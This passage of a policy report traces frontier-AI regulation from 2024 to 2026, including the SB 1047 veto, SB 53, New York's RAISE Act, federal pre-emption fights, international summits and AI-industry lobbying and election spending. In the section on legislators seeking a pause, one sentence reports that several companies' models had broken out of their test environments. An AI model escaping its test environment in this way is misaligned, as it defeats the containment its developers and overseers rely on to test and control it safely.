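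Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. The industry could point to these Democrats when critics called its opposition purely commercial, and OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi in its letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and another California Democrat, Ro Khanna, when it asked for a veto. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz called the opposition the most bipartisan and broad he had ever seen, according to ThePrint. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. California's legislature nevertheless passed it by about three to one in each house at the end of August.

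### The reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that regulation should be based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

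Newsom objected that SB 1047 did too little about small models, which was almost the opposite of the industry's complaint. Companies had said the bill might reach too many small developers, and supporters had raised the thresholds to reassure them. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the supporters' side, doubted that anyone really wanted a veto for Newsom's reason. His argument had some basis, because the Assembly committee had also thought that models below the threshold might one day be capable of critical harm, and the fixed cost floor would have made it hard to include cheap models. But that was a reason to strengthen the bill, and Newsom did not propose a stronger one.

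He preferred to regulate how AI is used, but a terrorist would ignore such rules. IBM's 2023 proposal to the Senate had the same weakness.

Astral Codex Ten blamed the veto on rich investors close to Newsom, including his donor Ron Conway. It relied on anonymous supporters of the bill and did not show what the investors had told Newsom. He had already warned in May that over-regulating could put California in "a perilous position", so he may have needed little persuading.

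### SB 53: publish the plan, without the liability

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener included much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. In 2024, Anthropic had asked for the same 15-day deadline.

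The law left out SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its annual audits. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model with $200 million in computing costs could have faced a first penalty of $20 million. A company that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it may well comply with the law. In 2024 Anthropic warned that transparency alone could let companies declare "very weak" practices and face only public disapproval.

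These changes also removed most of the dispute about open-weight models. SB 53 does not make Meta liable for harm caused by someone else's modified version of Llama, although victims can still sue under ordinary law. Meta must explain how it manages catastrophic risk, but it can then release the weights without first meeting a new legal safety standard.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It still preferred a federal law but argued that AI would advance before federal lawmakers agreed on one. The company already published the kind of policy that SB 53 required, so it would have to change little to comply, and the law would require its rivals to publish one too.

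OpenAI did not formally oppose the bill. In August Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed the European code. The change would have spared companies some duplicated paperwork, but it would also have left California relying on promises that other governments enforced. The final law made a narrower concession, letting the state accept compliance with suitable federal rules in place of its own incident-reporting rules.

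Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, praised its treatment of start-ups but objected that it still regulated how companies developed AI. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Companies could therefore sound cooperative while groups that represented them fought it, though members did not necessarily agree with their association's position.

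### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had campaigned for SB 53. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed other non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

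OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Musk, who was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded its critics and whether they were coordinating with him. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk, its opponent in a lawsuit, was paying the groups that supported him. That reason explains its demand for messages about a state bill much less well, because the bill was not at issue in the lawsuit. OpenAI may have been looking for signs of coordination, but whatever its motive, a small group would have had to spend money and time on lawyers. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

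### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version it passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have required them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

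Frontier developers said less in their own names about New York's RAISE Act than they had about California's SB 1047. Much of the opposition came through groups such as Tech:NYC, which represents New York City's technology companies, and the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, criticized the bill as a state law that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic said he worried that it was too broad and might burden smaller companies, but Anthropic took no formal position. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill, replied that it did not apply to small companies.

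Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, replaced the computing-cost test with a revenue threshold of $500 million, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office within its financial regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and asked for a national law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless federal attempts to override state AI laws succeed first.

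### Positions on the three bills

The table separates positions that companies and investors took in their own names from those of trade associations. A dash means no prominent public position.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In their own names** | | | |
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Asked California to accept federal or EU commitments | Welcomed the amended act; wanted a national law |
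| Anthropic | Judged that benefits likely outweighed costs | Endorsed | Had concerns in June; welcomed the amended act |
| Google | Opposed | — | — |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction | — |
| Elon Musk and xAI | Supported | — | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Praised its treatment of start-ups; objected to regulating development | A partner attacked it |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | — | — |
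| **Trade associations** | | | |
| Venture capital association (NVCA) | Opposed | — | — |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Not listed here; New York groups appear below |
| Tech:NYC and AI Alliance | — | — | Opposed the bill before its amendment |

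## Votes, executive orders and summit declarations

By the end of 2025, the only American laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models came from the states. National governments had responded to the calls for restraint with orders, declarations and draft laws, but none had adopted a pause. In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and China signed a warning that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Two years later the US government had cancelled its main federal rule on frontier models, and the president was trying to stop the states from writing their own.

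### Biden's reporting duty and its end

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it gave no official the power to stop one. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. Requiring licences or imposing a pause would probably have needed a new statute.

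The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey, which major developers and cloud providers had answered by September 2024, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That month the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025) calculated in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this would be 333 hours each for 15 companies. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the bureau that its estimate was much too low. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump took office.

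Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, 20 January 2025. He later called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A few hundred hours of paperwork would not have paralyzed companies of that size, but Trump may have been thinking of Biden's instructions to agencies on discrimination, employment and consumer protection.

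Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes two of the plan's recommendations, both aimed at the states. Federal agencies would limit AI funding to states whose rules might make the money less effective, and the Federal Communications Commission would check whether state AI laws interfered with its work. The plan also recommends research on how to control AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The administration thus accepted that AI could be dangerous but objected to binding duties on companies.

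That objection weakened for a time in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the White House was studying an order that would allow the release of such models only "after they've been proven safe", which would have amounted to licensing. The order Trump signed in June only invited companies to give the government early access. The administration had opposed approval rules on principle, but CSIS reports that on 12 June it used export controls, without waiting for Congress, to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

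### From Bletchley to Paris

British prime minister Rishi Sunak said on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Unlike many company leaders who argued that the evidence was too thin, Sunak concluded that the government should help collect it, and he set up a public institute to test models.

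Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. China signed alongside the United States, which was a diplomatic success for Sunak, though the text committed neither to anything specific. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further. They agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to prepare proposals before the third summit, in Paris. China did not sign that statement. (Companies made their own promises at Seoul, which a later section covers.)

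The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such thresholds. Its title, "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", shows how far the hosts had shifted the summit's focus.

| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harm mentioned | "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
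| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Not mentioned |
| Developers | Have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of frontier systems | Signatories "note the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits |
| Main aims | A shared scientific understanding of the risks, and national policies based on it | Wider access, openness, good jobs, competition and lower energy use |
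| Limits on development | None | None |
| United States and United Kingdom | Both signed | Both refused |
| China | Signed | Signed |

In his speech at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also told governments to be suspicious when a large incumbent asked for safety rules, because the rules might benefit it. The investor Marc Andreessen had made that argument in 2023, and by February 2025 it was the stated view of the US government.

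The British government refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason. A spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions of national security. The Paris text hardly mentions catastrophic risk, so a government worried about that risk had good reason to dislike the text, and the list of signatories is a poor guide to which governments took the risk seriously. Britain may also have refused partly to stay close to Washington, although ministers denied this.

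In the UK, Sunak's government declined to legislate on frontier AI. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government restated that intention in the King's Speech in July. Ministers then postponed the bill several times. In June 2025 they were reported to want a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which would take at least another year. By the end of 2025 they had published no bill, and frontier developers faced no new British law.

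### China's rules

China regulated the release of chatbots earlier than any Western country. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, companies waited for clearance before launching. The system was closer to licensing than anything the US Congress passed, but its main purpose was political control, since the measures require content to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they did not slow the training of stronger models.

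At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump published his Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Alongside the proposal, his government published a global action plan that called for common safety standards, open-source models and help for poorer countries. The proposals would have given China a larger part in writing international rules and included no halt to development. They suggest that Beijing did not reject all regulation, but they are not evidence that it would have joined a pause.

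### Ten years without state laws

The fight over pre-emption began in the House of Representatives, which passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. A two-page provision in the bill, which ran to more than one thousand pages, would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions.

That vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium, because they were voting on the whole bill, which also cut taxes and changed health insurance for the poor. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and admitted in June that she had not known about the clause. She said she would have voted no if she had known, and that change would have been enough to defeat the bill. The Democrats' votes against the bill are no better as evidence, since they would have opposed it without the clause.

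The Senate had to redesign the moratorium because Republicans were using a special procedure for budget bills, which needs only a simple majority but excludes measures with no real effect on federal money. Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore made observing the moratorium a condition of receiving funds. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, his text of 5 June tied it to $500 million of new money within a federal broadband programme. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that revised wording put the programme's full $42 billion at risk, but Insurance Journal (2025) described the penalty as covering only the new $500 million. The difference mattered to the states because an average share of $500 million is $10 million each, which a large state could easily refuse, while an average share of $42 billion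 is $840 million.

Some Republican senators also objected because they thought their own states had valuable AI laws and did not want to endanger popular internet grants, Axios (2025) reported. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. Cantwell called the result "Section 230 on steroids", IAPP reported, a reference to the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether.

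The amendment passed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the moratorium. Each senator had to take a side in public on a single question, which makes the roll call much better evidence than a vote on a package. It proves that the moratorium could not pass that night, but it exaggerates the opposition to pre-emption. Cruz, who had written the moratorium and spent weeks defending it, voted to remove it. Once the compromise had collapsed and the clause was going to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it.

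AI companies also disagreed about the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for federal pre-emption of those laws in March 2025, and lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed senators to keep the moratorium. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, however, said publicly that blocking regulation would hold the field back. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt" in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency rule instead. He argued that ten years was a very long time in AI and that Congress had no plan to replace the state laws.

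### The defence bill and the December order

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were again circulating language in November to block enforcement of state AI laws, this time hoping to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Few members want to vote against soldiers' pay because of an unrelated clause. Trump publicly supported the plan, but the leaders dropped it in early December. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Members never voted on the measure, so there is no record of who would have supported it.

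On 11 December, Trump acted against state AI laws without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he told federal bodies to use their existing powers. The Attorney General was to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states with laws on the list would lose access to broadband money left over after the networks had been paid for. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when a state law that requires an AI model to change truthful answers conflicts with federal law. Two of the president's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

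The order gives one example of an objectionable state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and does not mention laws on catastrophic risk. But it tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Trump's lawyers could use that clause against California's Senate Bill 53, whose main requirement is disclosure. The order's promise to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and government use of AI covers only the draft statute. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although the White House said it would not target such laws.

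Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). States had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, and Republicans had written some of them. The FTC did propose a policy statement warning companies that they might be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to satisfy laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. But by July 2026, Colorado had already repealed the law that the administration kept citing, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado in October.

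### How many state laws bind frontier developers

Supporters of pre-emption argued that companies could not be expected to obey fifty different sets of rules. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more that had been proposed. Most of these concerned particular uses of AI, such as political deepfakes or automated hiring. When the Senate voted on the moratorium, no state had a law in force on catastrophic risk from frontier models. When Trump signed his order in December, only California had enacted such a law, and it had not yet taken effect.

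New York and Illinois had followed by the summer of 2026, bringing the total to three. Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills. The table draws on comparisons by CSIS and the accounting firm KPMG.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
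| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

A developer could meet most of these duties by following the strictest version of each. It would publish one safety plan, report every serious incident within 72 hours and hire an auditor. It would still have to deal with three regulators and check small differences in definitions, but the three systems are far from incompatible. IAPP called New York's decision to bring its law into line with California's a "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. The decision suggests that states can reduce a patchwork without Congress by copying one another. However, each new state can also add a duty, as Illinois did with its audit requirement, so the patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction than as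 a description of current law.

Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies have to comply with California's law. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS, at least three models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, had passed the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations by May 2026. Brookings is wrong to claim that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Developers rarely publish how many operations they use in training, so outsiders cannot be sure exactly which companies the law covers.

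The evidence on compliance costs is poor. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how long a developer would need to comply with New York's bill as it stood that June. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart opposed the bill, and a language model's guess is weak evidence of how long compliance would take. The June version also required outside audits, which legislators later removed.

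Even the highest of these figures, 2,810 hours, is small for a frontier developer. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a Californian government study, that work would cost about $283,000. If all fifty states passed such a law and a company could reuse none of its work, the first year would cost about $14 million. That is 2.8 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.2 per cent for Anthropic at its late-2025 revenue. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, fines and product delays, which could cost much more than paperwork. Trade associations have complained that official estimates were too low, but no developer has published its own costs.

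Laws on ordinary uses of AI cost far more in total because they apply to so many businesses. In the same Californian study, summarised by Rinehart, the estimated first-year cost of the state's rules on automated decisions was about $835 million, spread over tens of thousands of companies. A national employer that had to follow many different versions of such rules would have good reason to complain. The patchwork argument is therefore a good one against state rules on hiring software, though it is weak against requirements for safety plans from a handful of the richest AI companies.

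The White House framework of March 2026 nearly reverses these priorities. According to Biometric Update, it would let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but would not let them regulate AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. This argument concerns which level of government should be in charge, and it would apply even if all fifty states passed identical laws.

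### Divisions inside both parties

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium in 2025. So did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. The moratorium divided Republicans who wanted fewer rules for business from those who wanted to defend the powers of the states or who distrusted technology companies on child safety. Illinois passed its frontier AI law almost unanimously in 2026, with Republican votes.

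Most Democrats opposed the moratorium, but some accepted pre-emption in return for federal rules. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published a draft that would for three years override state laws on model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which LawAI, a legal research institute, said would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would add federal duties on catastrophic risk and cybersecurity.

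Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. LawAI joked that the draft was a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The draft would also have suspended a Californian law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought that a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent start. It objected to the terms offered in return for pre-emption, whereas Cantwell had objected in 2025 that the states were getting nothing in return.

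### Legislators who wanted licences or a pause

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that would require developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent body and obtain a licence. The senators had taken up Sam Altman's licensing idea from that May, but without his exemption for existing models, which would have limited the burden on OpenAI. The Senate never voted on the framework.

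On 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed California's law, the same two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over information about their systems. It would have banned them from releasing a model without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. But it set no minimum score, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests. The bill was weaker in that respect than the 2023 licence but much stronger than anything else before Congress, and it did not reach a vote either.

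Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, moved towards a pause more gradually. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on building new data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. This would limit the supply of computing power without stopping anyone from training a model in an existing data centre. On 10 August 2026, after several companies' models had broken out of their test environments, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to "Pause AI development". He told them, "That moment is here", quoting earlier promises by each company to stop if its models became too dangerous.

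Sanders did not say how long the pause should last, which models it should cover or what would end it, so his request was vaguer than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. He also left out Google and xAI, which could have continued development even if the three companies he addressed had agreed to pause. He warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not, but support for a pause in the Senate was far short of a majority.

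In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a bipartisan draft that was closer to licensing. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Supporters of strict rules might value a federal power to stop a release more than several state laws that require only published plans, but for opponents of state laws, that power was a large concession to make for uniform rules. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. By then, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing Congress was a weak one on electricity bills, according to News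 From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

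## Lobbying budgets and election spending

AI companies and their investors spent far more on American politics in 2025 than in 2023. It is harder to tell how much of that money went towards fighting or supporting rules for frontier models, because companies' lobbying reports don't separate spending on AI from spending on other issues. Election funds disclose more, but many of their advertisements were not about AI.

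### What a lobbying report leaves out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file public reports. Each report lists the lobbyists, the subjects they raised and the sum involved, but not whether the client wanted a bill passed or stopped. cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* examines one of Microsoft's reports for the last quarter of 2024, when it paid $60,000 to the Washington firm West Front Strategies. The report lists AI alongside cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance, websites' liability for their users' posts, competition policy and patents. It does not split the fee by subject, so Microsoft's spending on AI through the firm would be $60,000 if the lobbyists discussed nothing else, but $7,500 if they gave the eight subjects equal time.

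The federal lobbying disclosure form has categories for taxes, trade and defence but none for AI, so filers mention AI in a free-text box, which researchers search for related terms. *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. The search misses anyone who discussed data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure". It also counts a lobbyist who raised AI once in the year the same as one who worked on nothing else.

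The table combines their counts with spending totals from several reports on the filings. The 2024 totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are approximate because I had to work backwards from 2025 growth rates.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 lobbyists; no total given | About $1.8 million; 18 lobbyists | Nearly $3 million |
| Anthropic | $210,000 | About $0.7 million | $3.1 million |
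| Nvidia | — | About $0.6 million | Almost $5 million |
| Meta | — | — | $26.3 million, more than in 2024 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | — | — | More than in 2024; about $3.7 million in the first quarter |
| Microsoft | — | — | Slightly less than in 2024 |
| Lobbyists reporting AI work | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Organisations reporting AI lobbying | — | 648 | More than 1,000 |

The 2025 totals for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, and those for Meta and Nvidia from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Anthropic's first-year figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and the number of OpenAI lobbyists from OpenSecrets. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* compares the larger companies'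 budgets with those of the year before. Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, so a search under one name misses part of its spending. Its quarterly figure is derived from a comparison in Fortune (2026). The two counts of organisations use different methods. The 2024 count, from OpenSecrets data in *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), covers companies lobbying on AI, while Tanglis and O'Grady also include data centres and autonomous vehicles.

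Meta spent more than eight times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in 2025, but Meta also runs social networks, and its total includes any lobbying of Congress on privacy, children's safety or competition. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their totals are closer to an AI lobbying budget, though they may include spending on copyright, power supply or export controls as well as safety rules. Anthropic's spending grew about fifteenfold in two years, during which the company supported some of the rules that other developers opposed. Nvidia's spending rose suddenly while the US government was revising its limits on chip exports, and those revisions probably explain more of the rise than any proposal to slow AI development does.

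Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Clients do not divide their payments by subject, so the estimate depends on how much of each mixed contract the analyst attributes to AI. Most of the work may not have concerned frontier models. Software and services companies accounted for only 30 per cent of the corporate lobbying relationships that Tanglis and O'Grady found, and Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28 lobbyists who reported AI work. Tanglis and O'Grady say that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their counts cannot establish this because they do not distinguish lobbyists who sought safety laws from those who opposed them.

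Much advocacy does not appear in a company's own federal filings. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI issues in 2025, more than any single company. The Data Center Coalition nearly tripled its quarterly lobbying spending that year, from $125,000 to $360,000, according to OpenSecrets. Its members include OpenAI and Anthropic, which disagreed about state AI laws but shared a lobbyist on data centres through the coalition. Federal reports also omit lobbying in state capitals, where the most important bills were, and generally omit grants to think tanks.

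Political donations can be far larger than lobbying budgets. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The couple donated their own money, so the company's lobbying total doesn't include it.

### Spending in Brussels

The technology industry's annual lobbying budget in the European Union rose by about 55 per cent between 2021 and 2025, from €97 million to €151 million, and stood at €113 million in 2023. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated these totals from the EU's transparency register, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

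MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reported that AI was the industry's most frequent lobbying topic in the first half of 2025 and that the largest companies held an average of three lobbying meetings a day. The €151 million covers the whole digital industry and all its EU lobbying, including on the rules for online platforms that the US government was also pressing Brussels to change. It therefore does not measure spending on the AI Act, just as Meta's US total does not measure spending on AI. A later figure of €73 million for 2026 covers only large technology companies, so it does not mean that spending had halved.

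### The industry's election funds

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in initial funding. A super PAC is an American political fund that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future wanted a single national rulebook for AI that would override state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from the Brockmans. Other donors included the investor Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. By early 2026 the fund planned to spend $125 million on the midterm elections (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026).

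Meta announced two funds in August and September 2025 and promised tens of millions of dollars to each. One, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, covered Meta's home state, and the other, the American Technology Excellence Project, covered state elections elsewhere. Both aimed to elect state politicians who favoured AI development and light regulation. Meta had good reason to focus on the states, since the Senate had just refused to stop them from passing AI laws.

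Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shared one of its leaders. Fairshake had spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and claimed credit when he lost. It also spent smaller sums on many races that its candidates were almost certain to win, which rewarded friendly politicians and gave it an impressive record of wins. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from legislators' fear of that record.

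Leading the Future runs one arm for each party, and their advertisements could contradict each other. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, praised a candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, its Republican arm supported Chris Gober, whom an advertisement called a "MAGA warrior". Either advertisement could persuade voters without their forming a view about AI. Koltai (2026) found both in a study of more than 300 advertising campaigns, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

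### Who paid for the other side

Groups that wanted stricter rules had depended largely on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supported the Center for AI Safety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a very large sum to the Future of Life Institute. Moskovitz also had ties to the industry as an early investor in Anthropic. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, so supporters of regulation needed separate organisations to do so.

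The largest was Public First, which, like its rival, has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to the group's non-profit, Public First Action, about thirteen times what the company had spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Dario Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers gave to the group's super PACs. Gage also describes an allied fund backed by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and another backed by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Teachers' unions and AI employees funded Guardrails Alliance, which attacked candidates it associated with the industry.

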